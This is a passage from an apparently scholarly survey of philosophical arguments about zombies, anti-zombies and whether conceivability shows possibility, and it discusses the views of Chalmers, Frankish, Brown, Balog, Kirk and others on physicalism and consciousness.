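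Brown can answer that science may change what we are able to conceive. In a comment on the 2009 post about zombie arguments, he suggested that zombies seem conceivable only because nobody can yet fill in P, the full physical description. If we could, we might see that it entails experience. On this view, the question remains a priori, but brain science would supply what we need to answer it. The full description might also leave zombies looking as coherent as they do now.

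Brown restated his position in 2025. According to Cortesi, he still aims to engage dualists on their own terms, and he urges physicalists to keep trying to explain consciousness in a fully physical framework, because one can accept that consciousness is real without accepting that it is irreducibly non-physical. It is enough for that purpose that anti-zombies seem conceivable and nobody has shown that they aren't, but the derivation needs them to be ideally conceivable. Someone who follows Brown can therefore say that physics entails experience if anti-zombies are ideally conceivable and CP is true, but cannot yet assert that physics does entail experience.

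## Whether conceivability shows possibility

Even if no amount of reasoning would reveal a contradiction in the idea of an anti-zombie, nothing would follow about what physics entails unless CP is true. The derivation uses CP twice. Step 2 infers from the conceivability of a conscious bare world that such a world is possible, and step 4 uses the contrapositive of CP to infer from the impossibility of zombies that they are inconceivable.

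### What remains if CP is false

If CP is false, a conscious bare world may be ideally conceivable but impossible, so step 2 fails. Step 4 also fails, because even if we showed in some other way that zombies are impossible, it would not follow that a priori reasoning rules them out. Step 3 is unaffected because it depends on T, not CP. At most one of the two scenarios is possible, but both may be ideally conceivable, so we cannot infer from their conceivability which one is possible.

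Cortesi points out that what we should believe in that case depends on our other reasons. Independent reasons for physicalism lead to type-B physicalism, and independent reasons for dualism lead to type-B dualism. People who have neither kind of reason, and see no way of getting one, will be agnostic.

Type-B physicalists accept that PT necessitates Q but deny that it entails Q a priori. Anyone who argues from anti-zombies to a priori entailment therefore has to show that their position is untenable.

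### Strong necessities

Type-B physicalists often compare the link between brains and experiences to "Water is H2O", which is also necessary and a posteriori. Chalmers thinks the comparison fails. He calls "Water is H2O" a weak necessity, because its primary intension is false in the XYZ world. A strong necessity would be an a posteriori truth whose primary intension is true in every possible world. If zombies are ideally conceivable and no possible world fits what we conceive, then "if PT then Q" is a strong necessity.

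The negative version of CP is equivalent to the claim that there are no strong necessities. If a priori reasoning does not rule out a statement, but no possible world makes its primary intension true, then its negation is a strong necessity. Conversely, the negation of any strong necessity is a counterexample to this version of CP.

Chalmers also puts the dispute in terms of scenarios, which are complete hypotheses about our world that a priori reasoning cannot rule out. Type-B physicalists agree that there are zombie scenarios, but deny that any possible world corresponds to them. Chalmers holds that every scenario has a corresponding possible world.

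In his 1996 book, Chalmers gave six reasons for rejecting strong necessities, and he still accepts most of those reasons. He argued that other a posteriori necessities provide no precedent for them. They would also be much more radical than Kripke's necessities, because they require two separate ranges of worlds, while Kripke's require only two ways of describing the same worlds. Accepting them would mean adding kinds of possibility ad hoc, and it is doubtful whether they are coherent. They would be brute facts that nothing explains. Finally, the only motive for positing one between brains and experiences is to save materialism. This last reason is weaker than the others, because type-B physicalists can have evidence for physicalism that has nothing to do with conceivability. Chalmers later grants that such evidence counts for something.

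Chalmers has since sketched a more general argument. We need a range of coherent scenarios anyway, to make sense of what people suppose and infer. A physicist who wonders whether the laws of nature are different from what we think is considering coherent alternatives, even if the actual laws could not have been otherwise. We can also account for Kripke's examples by evaluating statements at these scenarios in two ways, as actual and as counterfactual. Chalmers concludes that we don't need a second, narrower range of "really" possible worlds, and that positing one would make our knowledge of possibility mysterious. If possibility were independent of conceivability, he asks, why shouldn't there be just one possible world, or 37?

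In *What's Wrong with Strong Necessities?*, Goff and Papineau reply separately to this argument. Papineau denies that possibility has anything to do with conceivability. He assumes, as many philosophers do, that nobody could have had a different father, although anyone could have been born somewhere else. His own father was Owen Papineau, and he was born in Como. It is just as conceivable that Owen was not his father as that he was not born in Como, and once we take both facts as given, denying either is equally contradictory. So it is hard to see how conceivability could explain why only his father is essential to him. Papineau suggests that possibility instead reflects the different ways causes could have made history go, and that we have no reason to expect what we can conceive to match these.

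The example raises a problem for Chalmers's explanation of CP, but it is not a counterexample to CP, because the necessity is weak. There is a possible world where a man with Papineau's name and career has a different father. If we discovered that this world was ours, we should conclude that Papineau's father was not Owen.

Goff accepts that possibility depends on conceivability, but only on what he calls transparent conceivability, where we know what we are conceiving of. The concept of a sphere is transparent, because anyone who has it knows what it is for something to be spherical, but the concept "David's favourite shape" is not, even if it refers to the same shape. A "radically opaque" concept would reveal nothing substantial about what it refers to. If our concepts of pain and of a certain firing pattern were both radically opaque, they could refer to the same thing without our being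 able to tell a priori. We could then conceive of one without the other even if no possible world contained one without the other. Goff, like Chalmers, defines possibility in terms of conceivability, so Chalmers's worry about an unexplained kind of possibility does not arise. Goff does not use this to defend physicalism, and he thinks the way to attack it is to show that we conceive of pain transparently.

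### Whether consciousness could be an exception

A type-B physicalist might concede that there are no strong necessities anywhere else but argue that our concepts of experience are special. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin hold that we think about brains and about experiences with separate mental faculties. A pain and the corresponding brain state would then seem separable to us even if they were the same state.

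Chalmers replies that this accounts for only half of what needs explaining. We presumably also use separate processes to think about colours and shapes, which helps explain why we can conceive of red squares, but nobody infers that red squares are impossible. An explanation of a strong necessity must cover both why a scenario is conceivable and why its conceivability is misleading.

Brian Loar tried to supply the second part. Someone who has learned to recognise a kind of cactus by sight may not know that it is the species described in a botany book. Loar thinks we similarly recognise a pain directly, without knowing that it is the brain state described in a neuroscience book. Chalmers replies that the person recognises the cactus by an appearance that some other plant could have had. He says this is why the person's concept and the book's concept can refer to one species without the person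 knowing it, and why there is a possible world where they refer to different species. Loar denies that we recognise pain by a feature that something else could have had, so Chalmers concludes that the cactus is not a precedent for a pain being a brain state.

A physicalist may answer that identities need no explanation, since nothing makes Cicero the same man as Tully. Even if that is right, we can explain why "Cicero is Tully" is not a priori. In some possible worlds the two names trace back to different men, and we cannot tell by reasoning alone that ours is not one of them. Type-B physicalists have no such worlds to appeal to in the case of pain, so they have to explain our ignorance of the identity entirely by how we think. Balog tries to do this with the comparison with quotation described above. The comparison may explain why the pain and the brain state seem distinct if they are identical,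 but it does not give someone who doubts the identity a reason to accept it.

### Sets and composite objects

Cutter takes two further counterexamples to CP from recent work by Jonathan Schaffer. Many philosophers hold that, necessarily, if Confucius exists, so does the set whose only member is Confucius. But we can apparently conceive of a world with all the people and objects in ours but no sets. Many also hold that particles arranged in the shape of a chair must compose something, yet we seem able to conceive of such particles composing nothing.

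The distinction between primary and secondary intensions does not help here. "Set", "member" and "compose" do not seem to be like "water", which would have referred to something else if our rivers had contained a different liquid. So we cannot say that the thinker is conceiving of some other, possible situation. Chalmers observed that many alleged counterexamples, such as mathematical truths that nobody could ever know, threaten only the negative version of CP, because nobody can positively imagine that such a truth is false. Cutter's cases are more troubling, since he thinks we can positively conceive of a world without sets or composite objects.

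A defender of CP could deny that the principles about sets and composition are necessary. Chalmers responds this way to the example of a necessary God, whose existence he thinks is at best contingent if it is not a priori. But this response is awkward for chairs, because if some world has exactly our particles and no chairs, then chairs are something over and above the particles by the test that dualists apply to experience. It seems better to say that the chairless world is not ideally conceivable, because anyone who fully understands what a chair is can see that particles in a certain arrangement are enough for there to be one. Cutter is inclined to disagree, and if he is right, type-B physicalists have the precedent they need. The case of sets would help them less, because even if Confucius could not exist without the corresponding set, the set might not be physical, whereas a chair plausibly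 is.

Allen and Cumpa, in *The Necessity of Conceivability*, object that zombies can refute physicalism only if they are conceivable in every possible world, since otherwise their conceivability would be a fallible guide. But conceiving is a mental process, presumably with physical causes, and Chalmers thinks that causes could have had different effects. He would therefore have to make an ad hoc exception for conceiving, or accept necessary causal connections in general, which would undermine his argument. A defender of CP can reply that ideal conceivability depends on what follows a priori, whether or not any particular thinker works it out. Similarly, 2 + 2 would still be 4 in a world whose strange laws made every calculator display 5 for that sum.

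### Physicalism and a necessary God

The objections so far concern particular kinds of statement. Peter Marton (1998) and Scott Sturgeon (2000) tried to derive a contradiction from CP by applying it to physicalism itself. In a version close to the one that Chalmers and Frankish give, with PT in place of their P, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is conceivable that □(PT → Q).
2. By CP, ◇□(PT → Q), where the diamond means "in some possible world".
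3. In the modal logic S5, if ◇□A then □A.
4. So □(PT → Q).

The rule in line 3 does not hold for every kind of necessity. There might have been a law that nothing moves faster than a snail. The laws of nature would then make it necessary that nothing overtakes a snail, but it does not follow that our laws make this necessary. S5 is the standard logic for metaphysical necessity because philosophers usually take metaphysical possibility to be unrestricted. Every world is then possible relative to every other, so the same things are necessary in every world. If "if PT then Q" is necessary in even one world, it is necessary in ours.

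But it also seems conceivable that □(PT → Q) is false. By CP, this is possible, and in S5 a claim that is possibly not necessary is not necessary. So if both claims are conceivable, CP leads to a contradiction, and we should reject CP. Frankish reports that Marton also used this reasoning to shift the burden of proof. If physicalism in this sense is false, it is necessarily false, and so by CP it is inconceivable. Dualists who accept CP therefore have to show that physicalism is inconceivable.

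Stephen Yablo's 1999 argument has the same form. It seems conceivable that there is a God who exists necessarily, and also that there is no such God. By CP, both are possible. But if it is possible that a God exists in every world, then one does exist in every world, so it cannot also be possible that there is no such God.

Chalmers replies that a necessarily existing God is not ideally conceivable. We can easily conceive of an omniscient being, but to conceive that it exists necessarily, we must also conceive that no godless world is possible, even though a godless world is conceivable. That means conceiving that CP is false. Chalmers thinks CP is a priori, and therefore that its falsity is not ideally conceivable. He has to say this because CP is necessarily true if it is true at all. If its falsity were ideally conceivable, CP would imply that it could be false, and it would then be false.

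Chalmers also mentions a less ambitious reply, which is to restrict CP to non-modal claims. These describe what a world contains, not what is possible or necessary. He considers this restriction defensible and not entirely ad hoc, but prefers to keep CP general.

Chalmers's main reply is less convincing for physicalism than for God. Conceiving that physics necessitates experience amounts to conceiving that CP is false only if zombies are ideally conceivable. Type-A physicalists deny that they are, so they can accept both CP and □(PT → Q) without contradiction. The a priori status of CP therefore does not by itself count against physicalism. Chalmers also needs the premise that zombies are conceivable, which is why Frankish complains that Chalmers is setting one intuition against another.

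### Whether anti-zombies avoid the problem

Frankish and Brown answer that their own arguments require us to conceive only of a single world, not of a modal claim. Brown adds that we can conceive of such a world without knowing how consciousness could be physical, just as we can conceive that there is an unknowable truth without knowing what it is.

This answers the proposal to restrict CP, provided that T is not itself a modal claim. The restricted principle applies, for example, if T is read as an identity claim, but not if it is read as a necessitation claim. The restriction would not affect the zombie argument, because its defenders don't need T. It would therefore favour dualists unless physicalists can explain "nothing else" in non-modal terms.

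But the answer does not affect Chalmers's main reply. If zombies are ideally conceivable and CP is a priori, that reply rules out anti-zombies whether or not their description contains a modal term. As Frankish says, a physicalist can run the same reasoning in reverse. Removing the modal claim from the premise therefore makes CP apply equally to zombies and anti-zombies, but it gives us no reason to prefer anti-zombies.

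Frankish also relies on the assumption behind S5. He infers that because our physics is sufficient for consciousness in the anti-zombie world, it is sufficient in ours. That inference works only if the facts about what is metaphysically sufficient for what are the same in both worlds.

### Whether zombie worlds are accessible from ours

Gualtiero Piccinini questions this assumption. In the standard semantics for modal logic, a statement is possible at a world if it is true in some world accessible from that world, and necessary if it is true in all accessible worlds. The rules of S5 hold even if the worlds fall into separate groups, with each world having access to every world in its own group and to none outside it.

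Suppose that there are two groups of worlds, one with a bare world that is conscious and one with a bare world that is not. Some worlds then contain zombies and others contain anti-zombies, without any contradiction in S5. Whether physicalism is true of our world depends on which group it is in. Piccinini therefore grants that zombies are possible but denies that this refutes physicalism. Dualists also have to assume that zombie worlds are accessible from ours, which he argues amounts to assuming that physicalism is false. If they insist on this, physicalists can equally insist that anti-zombie worlds are accessible. Piccinini concludes that traditional conceivability arguments cannot break the deadlock.

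A dualist can reply that a world inaccessible from ours is, by definition, not possible relative to ours, and that CP was always meant to be about this relative kind of possibility. If so, Piccinini has in effect rejected CP. He accepts that inaccessible worlds are impossible in this sense, but thinks we cannot assume that a world we can conceive of is accessible from ours. Like type-B physicalism, his position then allows that we might be able to conceive of zombies however well we reason, even though physics necessitates experience in our world. His objection also blocks the derivation at its second step, because we could infer nothing about our own group of worlds from a conscious bare world in another group.

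### Mirror arguments

In *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments*, Campbell, Copeland and Deng (2017) claim that the problem affects all arguments of this type. Such an argument infers from the conceivability of one claim that a rival claim is impossible. Its "mirror argument" uses the same principle to infer from the conceivability of the rival that the rival is possible.

For example, Kripke argued that pain cannot be identical to the firing of certain nerve fibres, because it is conceivable that they are distinct. The mirror argument starts from the premise that it is conceivable that they are identical. In the zombie argument, the rival claim is PT and Q, so the mirror of that argument is the first half of the anti-zombie argument.

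Defenders of the original argument cannot easily reject CP for the rival claim alone, since an exception there would cast doubt on their own use of CP. If they say that the rival is inconceivable, Campbell and colleagues ask how they know. Since "conceivable" here means free of contradiction, a reason to think the rival inconceivable is also a reason to think it contradictory and therefore impossible. That reason would make the original argument redundant. Campbell and colleagues compare such a philosopher to a burglar who, unable to open a window, breaks down the door, unlatches the window from inside, and then goes back out to climb in through it.

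Frankish's two conditions led to a similar charge of redundancy. Campbell and colleagues add that being unsure whether anti-zombies are contradictory does not help Chalmers. If he is 70 per cent confident that they are, Campbell and colleagues say, he should be 70 per cent confident that his argument is redundant and 30 per cent confident that it fails, and therefore certain that it is either redundant or unsuccessful.

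This argument overlooks that a refutation can exist without our having found it. Some mathematical tests prove that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Multiplying the factors together would prove this more directly, but the test is still useful to someone who does not know them. Similarly, if anti-zombies are contradictory, there may be a direct refutation that nobody has found. Someone with good evidence that zombies are coherent could learn from the zombie argument that such a refutation exists.

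The dilemma is more effective against people whose only evidence that zombies are coherent is that nobody has found a contradiction in them, because they have the same evidence for anti-zombies. Like Frankish's conditions, it is less effective against dualists who rely on positive conceivability, since they can reject anti-zombies without refuting physicalism by doing so. Physicalists who use anti-zombies to prove that zombies are impossible face the same dilemma, because the zombie argument has the same form as theirs and the opposite conclusion.

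Eddy Zemach tried to break the symmetry when defending Kripke against an earlier objection of this kind. He argued that if pain and nerve firings are distinct, we can still imagine them always occurring together and mistake this for imagining that they are identical. But if they are identical, we cannot make the opposite mistake by imagining one without the other, because to imagine one is to imagine the other. Campbell and colleagues answer that always occurring together is not identity, since two things may share a cause or coincide by chance. They allow that people might confuse constant co-occurrence with identity, but point out that this would not show the identity to be contradictory. Zemach's suggestion may still affect how much weight to give the impression that anti-zombies are coherent.

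### Conceivability as defeasible evidence

That would matter on a weaker view than CP, on which a scenario's conceivability is only a prima facie reason to believe that it is possible, and other evidence can outweigh that reason. This view avoids contradiction even if zombies and anti-zombies are both ideally conceivable, because the reason to believe that one of them is possible can be misleading.

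How the two reasons combine depends on how likely each is to mislead. Suppose exactly one of the scenarios is possible, and we initially consider each equally likely to be that one. Suppose also, for illustration, that a possible scenario always seems coherent to us and an impossible one seems coherent one time in ten. If both scenarios seem coherent, one of the impressions must be misleading. But we were equally likely to have both impressions whichever scenario is impossible, so the odds remain even. Likewise, someone who was 80 per cent confident of physicalism beforehand should still be 80 per cent confident.

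The result changes if one scenario is more likely than the other to seem coherent when it is impossible. Suppose Zemach is right that people readily confuse constant accompaniment with identity, so that anti-zombies would seem coherent three times in ten even if they were impossible. If the figure for zombies is still one in ten, the odds move from even to three to one in favour of zombies being possible, and so of dualism. Physicalists can argue for the opposite adjustment. Type-B physicalists maintain that the way we think about experience would make zombies seem coherent whether or not they were possible. If so, the apparent coherence of zombies is weaker evidence than that of anti-zombies. On this approach, theories about our concepts of experience affect how much weight each intuition deserves, even if they cannot show that either scenario is impossible.

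Someone who holds this view cannot complete step 4, whatever the probabilities turn out to be. They allow that a scenario may be ideally conceivable and still impossible, so even if they were certain that zombies are impossible, they could not infer that a priori reasoning rules zombies out. They could become confident that physics necessitates experience, but they would need a separate reason to think that anyone could deduce experience from physics.

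## From inconceivable zombies to a priori entailment

If the negative version of CP is true and a conscious bare world is ideally conceivable, then zombies are not ideally conceivable, which is the fourth step of the six-step argument. Cortesi infers the fifth step, that PT entails Q, by saying that if P∧¬Q is contradictory, "P entails Q" (his P includes T). Whether he is right depends on what "entails" means, because physics could imply experience in at least three ways.

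### Necessary implication, a priori implication and derivation

PT necessarily implies Q if there is no possible world where PT is true and Q is false. PT implies Q a priori if some possible thinker could know "if PT then Q" by reasoning alone.

The "if" here is the material conditional, which rules out only the case where PT is true and Q is false. In this sense, "if snow is white, then 2 + 2 = 4" is also a priori, because anyone who can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 can prove the whole conditional without using any fact about snow.

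Derivation is more demanding. To derive Q from PT, we have to start with the physical details, apply our understanding of words such as "pain", and work out who is in pain. Many philosophers think we could derive truths about water in this way. Someone who knew where all the H2O molecules are and how they behave could work out that they form a clear liquid that fills the lakes. Anyone who understands the word "water" would then see that this liquid is water.

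Cortesi's step establishes a priori implication directly, because ruling out "PT and not Q" establishes "if PT then Q". The step uses no premise about what pain is, what physics describes or how words get their meanings, so it does not provide a derivation. Cortesi writes that an ideal subject would detect a contradiction in the idea of a zombie. This suggests a clash between the meanings of words, but any a priori refutation would be enough.

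The conditional would also be trivially a priori if reasoning alone could rule out PT. But then "if PT then not Q" would be a priori too, and we would learn nothing about experience from either. The six-step argument avoids this problem because it starts from the premise that PT and Q are conceivable together, which implies that PT is conceivable.

Vagueness causes a smaller difficulty. We might want to call a statement inconceivable if reasoning shows that it is either false or indeterminate. Zombies could then be inconceivable even if, given PT, there were no fact of the matter about whether someone is conscious. This hardly matters if Q is "someone feels a searing pain", but it might if Q concerns a dim experience on the edge of sleep.

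### Zombies that nobody can imagine

Some critics of the zombie argument claim only that zombies are not positively conceivable, because nobody can coherently imagine one. Even if they are right, it does not follow that PT implies Q a priori. Suppose there were a mathematical truth that no possible thinker could prove. Nobody could know it a priori, even though its falsehood could not be coherently imagined. Chalmers doubts that arithmetic contains such truths but does not think the matter is obvious.

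To close the gap and reach a priori implication, a physicalist who accepts only the positive version of CP needs Chalmers's further premise that whatever is ideally negatively conceivable is also ideally positively conceivable. But the positive version and this premise together imply the stronger negative version, so the physicalist has then accepted that too.

### The detour through CP

An ideal reasoner might know "if PT then Q" by deriving experience from physics, or might know it only by a detour through CP. Frankish mentions the detour in passing. If his own argument works, he remarks, it gives us a roundabout a priori way to learn that our concepts of experience and of microphysics refer to the same things, even though reflection on the concepts themselves would not reveal this. (He does not use it himself, since he is defending a premise of the anti-zombie argument at that point and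 would be begging the question.)

Someone who takes the detour reasons from the coherence of a conscious bare world, through CP, to the impossibility of zombies, without having to examine any neurons. A well-known proof about the board game Hex is similar. It shows that the first player has a winning strategy on a board of any size, because assuming that the second player has one leads to a contradiction. Nobody knows what the strategy is on large boards. The detour would likewise convince someone that physics is enough for pain without showing how.

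The detour ignores the details of the physics, so it risks proving too much. If Balog's conscious rock is ideally conceivable in a world that contains nothing else, the detour shows that the rock's physics implies a priori that it is conscious. Few people would accept this. Her suggestion that experience requires some cognitive structure would exclude rocks, but the same question arises for a simple robot that has such a structure. We could not say whether a conscious version of each system is ideally conceivable without already knowing which physical systems are enough for consciousness.

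It is also unclear how a reasoner could know that the detour's premise is true, that is, that no reasoning would refute PT and Q together. Someone who had derived Q from PT, and knew that PT was coherent, would know this but would not need the detour. Someone without a derivation might find zombies just as coherent, and could argue from them to the opposite conclusion. So the detour is useful only to someone who has another reason to favour anti-zombies.

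### Balog's opposite conditional

Defenders of the zombie argument can claim a priori knowledge too. Their argument seems to rely partly on observation, because a zombie world refutes physicalism only if we actually have experiences that the zombies lack. Balog removes this reliance by moving Q into the conclusion. If zombies are possible and Q is true, then physicalism is false. So if the zombie argument is sound, we can know a priori that if Q is true, physicalism is false. We can then also know a priori that if physicalism is true, Q is false. This amounts to "if PT then not Q", where PT is the claim that our world is purely physical.

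Chalmers's answer to an earlier objection by Balog also depends on the role of Q. Balog pointed out that zombies could use the zombie argument to conclude that materialism is false in their world, where it is true. Chalmers replies that their argument has a false premise, because a zombie who says "someone is conscious" is wrong. Zombies could still accept the conditional conclusion, but they could infer nothing from it about their world.

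The two camps therefore disagree about which of two opposite conditionals is a priori, and both type-B positions say that neither is:

| Position | "If PT then Q" | "If PT then not Q" |
|---|---|---|
| Type-A and type-C physicalism | Necessary and a priori | Not necessary |
| Type-B physicalism | Necessary but not a priori | Not necessary |
| Type-A and type-C dualism | Not necessary | Necessary and a priori |
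| Type-B dualism | Not necessary | Necessary but not a priori |

A dualist who knows that if PT then not Q can stub a toe, feel pain, and conclude that the world is not purely physical. The physicalist's conditional, that if PT then Q, shows that pain is no reason to draw that conclusion, but it leaves open whether our world is purely physical.

### Functional concepts and the limits of physics

Physicalists could settle the dispute by deriving consciousness from physics. According to analytic functionalism, the word "pain" means something like "the state that injury typically causes and that typically makes people avoid its source and say 'ouch'". A complete physics implies that people have states that play this role, so on this view it also implies that they have pains. This derivation barely needs T, because adding angels to the world would not normally stop a brain state from playing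 this role.

Balog lists David Lewis and, in his later work, Frank Jackson among those who accept a functional or representational analysis of experience. Jackson introduced Mary in 1982 to argue against physicalism, but he later came to defend a priori physicalism, on which the physical truths imply all others a priori, including truths about experience. Polger explains in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction* that Jackson thinks physicalists must give the same kind of account of consciousness as of water, and that they need conceptual analysis to do so. Balog notes that analytic functionalists also have to explain why there seems to be a gap between physics and experience if there is none.

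Chalmers argues that no other kind of derivation is available. He holds that physics describes only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they affect one another and change. Zombies would be incoherent on ideal reflection only if there were a conceptual link between such descriptions and experience. The only link he finds remotely tenable is that concepts of experience are functional concepts. From the structure and dynamics of a brain, we could deduce that part of it detects damage and makes the body withdraw. If that were all we meant by "pain", we could deduce that there is pain. Chalmers denies that this is all we mean, so he concludes that we could not deduce pain from physics.

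If Chalmers is right, Brown cannot expect zombies to stop seeming conceivable once someone fills in P, because future physics would only supply more structure and dynamics. He also uses this argument against the objection that limited creatures like us cannot know what is ideally conceivable. We know that "0 = 1" is not ideally conceivable and that "someone exists" is, and Chalmers thinks the nature of physical concepts gives us good reason to make a similar judgement about zombies.

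Daniel Stoljar responds to the argument by suggesting that when we conceive of zombies, we may be holding fixed only the properties that physical theory describes, and not the intrinsic properties that underlie them. If P described these too, zombies might be inconceivable. Chalmers takes the suggestion seriously but classifies it as Russellian monism. The suggestion would support the claim that physics implies experience only if an ideal physics described intrinsic natures, which Chalmers thinks unlikely.

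Chalmers's argument is strong against derivations, since physicalists who reject functional analyses have not found another link between the concepts. But it does not directly address the detour, which relies on CP instead of such a link. Chalmers assumes that only a conceptual link could make zombies incoherent, and someone who takes the detour can reject this assumption.

### The conditional analysis of "consciousness"

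John Hawthorne, Robert Stalnaker and David Braddon-Mitchell independently proposed that the meaning of "consciousness" depends on what the world turns out to contain. (Stalnaker does not put it in quite these terms.) Majeed, in *A Priori Conditionals and the Conceivability of Zombies*, formulates the proposal for "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and uses "spooky states" for non-physical states of the kind dualists believe in:

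- If the actual world contains spooky states, "qualia" refers to them.
- If it does not, "qualia" refers to whatever states play the functional roles that physicalists associate with experience.

On this analysis, both conditionals are a priori. If PT is true, there are no spooky states, so experiences are the states that play the relevant roles, and P implies that people have such states. PT therefore implies Q a priori, which is the fifth step of the six-step argument.

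Unlike analytic functionalism, the conditional analysis needs T. Suppose everyone except Carl has spooky states, and Carl's brain is just like the brain of someone in pain. "Qualia" then refers to spooky states, so Carl feels nothing. P doesn't rule out spooky states, so it could be true in such a world. So "P and not Q" is conceivable, but "PT and not Q" is not.

Braddon-Mitchell uses the analysis to explain why the idea of zombies appeals to us. We can conceive that our world contains nonphysical states. If it did, a purely physical world without experience would be possible. So it is conceivable that zombies are possible, and he thinks we confuse this with the claim that zombies themselves are conceivable. Chalmers replies that once we separate the two claims, the idea of a zombie still seems just as free of contradiction.

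The main evidence for the second conditional is a thought experiment by Hawthorne. If an oracle told you that there are no spooky states, you would count whatever plays the role of pain as pain, rather than conclude that you had never been in pain. Braddon-Mitchell adds that philosophers who give up dualism usually look for a physical account of their experiences rather than deny that they have them.

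Torin Alter accepts that we would react to the oracle this way, but not that this makes the conditional a priori. We are more certain that we are conscious than of any theory of consciousness, and we know from experience that we are conscious. If you were standing in the rain and an oracle told you that there are no clouds anywhere, you would conclude that it can rain without clouds. But "if there are no clouds, it is raining" is not a priori, because you would be relying on feeling the rain. Chalmers agrees with Alter, and adds that the conditional about consciousness conflicts with our intuitions about zombies and Mary.

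Majeed thinks those intuitions beg the question here, and responds to Alter with a dilemma. The second conditional concerns the primary intension of "qualia", which is what the word would refer to if the world turned out a certain way. We cannot learn this by observation, so the conditional is either a priori or unknowable. Majeed also says that everyone in the debate agrees that if there are no spooky states, qualia are physical.

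But dualists can accept just the qualified claim that if there are no spooky states and we have experiences, then experiences are physical. This claim is a priori, but it assumes Q. A dualist who does not assume Q will say that "qualia" refers to nothing in a world without spooky states, so Alter's objection stands. Majeed also suggests that only a survey could settle how the ordinary concept works. For such a survey to answer Alter, respondents would have to set aside their knowledge that they themselves are conscious.

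### Kirk's argument against zombies

Robert Kirk used zombie-like creatures to argue against physicalism in the 1970s but later came to think them incoherent. In *Zapping the Zombies*, he argues against the view that a human being consists of a working body plus "e-qualia", non-physical properties that physical processes cause but that have no physical effects. He argues that anyone who finds zombies conceivable must also find this view conceivable, and that the view is incoherent. His argument does not rely on a functional definition of experience.

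On this view, e-qualia cannot affect one another either, because physical events cause all of them. But we think about our experiences, attend to them and compare them. These activities involve storing and retrieving information, which requires one change to cause another. E-qualia cannot cause changes, so the body must store and retrieve the information. Kirk asks what could make these bodily processes about the e-qualia.

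Kirk imagines a zombie twin, Zob, in whose world the laws of nature suddenly change. Zob's brain processes now produce moving pictures on the soles of his feet that match Kirk's visual experiences in every detail. Zob never notices the pictures, and they have no effect on him. Clearly his thoughts are not about them, even though his brain causes them and they mirror what happens in it. Kirk argues that the same would be true if Zob acquired e-qualia instead. They would be invisible and non-physical, but neither difference would help Zob think about them. So adding e-qualia to a zombie would not produce someone who is aware of their own experiences, as the view requires.

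A dualist can reply that an experience need not cause a thought in order to be its object. Chalmers holds a version of the theory that our concepts of present experiences contain those experiences. E-qualia might then be parts of thoughts, unlike the pictures on Zob's feet. Kirk could answer that calling an e-quale part of a thought does not explain how it contributes to thinking if all the mental processing would go on without it. The disagreement then depends on whether thinking about something requires being affected by it, which is no easier to settle than whether zombies are conceivable.

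Kirk also gives only a sketch of his reasons for claiming that anyone who accepts zombies must accept that e-qualia are conceivable. An interactionist who believes that experiences affect the brain may doubt this claim. If Kirk's argument succeeded, we could know a priori that there are no zombies without being able to derive experience from physics. The argument would provide the independent reason the detour needs for favouring anti-zombies, but it would also make the detour unnecessary.

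### An agent who could match experiences to brain states

In *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, Yetter-Chappell gives physicalists a different reason to accept a priori entailment. She assumes physicalism is true and describes a possible agent who could know, independently of experience, which physical state each experience is. One such agent would be enough, because a statement is a priori if any possible thinker could know it that way.

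She begins with the theory, which Balog also holds, that a thought about a present pain contains the pain. She models this with an imaginary computer that has two kinds of file. Descriptive files hold complete descriptions of the computer's possible internal states, while "constituted" files contain the states themselves. If a programmer instructed the computer to link a certain state with a certain description, the link would be arbitrary, like the one between a drawing of a triangle and the word "triangle". The programmer could just as easily have linked the state with the wrong description.

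Some descriptions, however, share the structure of what they describe. A grid of zeros and ones can represent a triangle point by point, and a computer could use this shared structure to match the grid to a drawing of the triangle. If only the drawing changed, the computer would no longer match them. Yetter-Chappell thinks a brain could match experiences to physical descriptions in the same way.

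Her hypothetical agent, Mary\*, has such a brain. She knows all the general physical truths, and when she first sees red, she immediately judges that this experience is a certain physical state. She is unaware of the matching process, just as we are unaware of how we recognise a valid inference. Yetter-Chappell argues that Mary\* has knowledge rather than reliable hunches, because the process operates on the state that makes her judgement true. We lack this ability, so zombies would seem conceivable to us however much physics we knew, which on this account is a quirk of our psychology and perhaps a rational defect.

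A type-B physicalist may object that Mary\* learns the identity by inspecting her experience, which would make her knowledge a posteriori. Needing the experience does not by itself make her knowledge a posteriori. We may have to see colours to acquire the concepts of red and green, yet we can then know by reasoning alone that nothing is both red and green all over. But Mary\*'s brain also compares the experience with a description, which looks more like introspection. Yetter-Chappell denies that Mary\*'s knowledge is introspective, and her argument against type-B physicalism depends on that denial.

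The argument gives dualists no reason to change their minds. If experience only accompanies a physical state, Mary\*'s brain will match the description to that state, and she will wrongly conclude that the experience is that state. But Yetter-Chappell addresses physicalists. If she is right, anyone convinced on other grounds that experience is physical can infer that physics entails experience a priori, without relying on CP.

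### Whether physics implies truths about water a priori

Chalmers thinks that physics implies the ordinary truths about water a priori but does not imply the truths about experience in this way, and he takes this difference as a sign that experience is not physical. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker challenged the contrast in 1999. If physics does not imply the truths about water a priori either, the lack of such an implication cannot show that something is non-physical, since water is physical.

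Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, defended the a priori implication. Polger reconstructs their model as follows:

1. H2O is the "waterish" stuff around here, the stuff with the characteristic features of water.
2. If H2O is the waterish stuff around here, then water is H2O.
3. So water is H2O.

Line 1 comes from the physics, together with information about where we are. Anyone who has the concept of water implicitly knows line 2. Block and Stalnaker object that nobody can provide an analysis of "water" that makes line 2 a priori. Chalmers and Jackson reply that having a concept does not require being able to define it. For example, readers of Edmund Gettier's cases can intuitively judge that someone with a justified true belief lacks knowledge, even though they cannot define "knowledge". Chalmers and Jackson think that, given a complete description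 of the world, we could likewise judge what counts as water without a definition.

Polger sides with Block and Stalnaker. He points out that nobody has ever deduced all the truths about water from physics, so the model shows at most how one kind of explanation could work. Chalmers and Jackson would also have to show that no other kind could satisfy a physicalist. Scientists might instead explain water by identifying it with H2O on empirical grounds, without any a priori link.

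Chalmers says that even if physics does not imply truths about water a priori, nobody can positively conceive of a "water-zombie" world, with all our physics but no water. Water would then be a counterexample only to the negative version of CP, and he could still rely on the positive version. Physicalists who argue from anti-zombies to a priori implication cannot do the same, because they need the negative version. They therefore need Chalmers and Jackson to be right that physics implies truths about water a priori, and cannot cite water as a precedent for physical truths that physics does not imply a priori.

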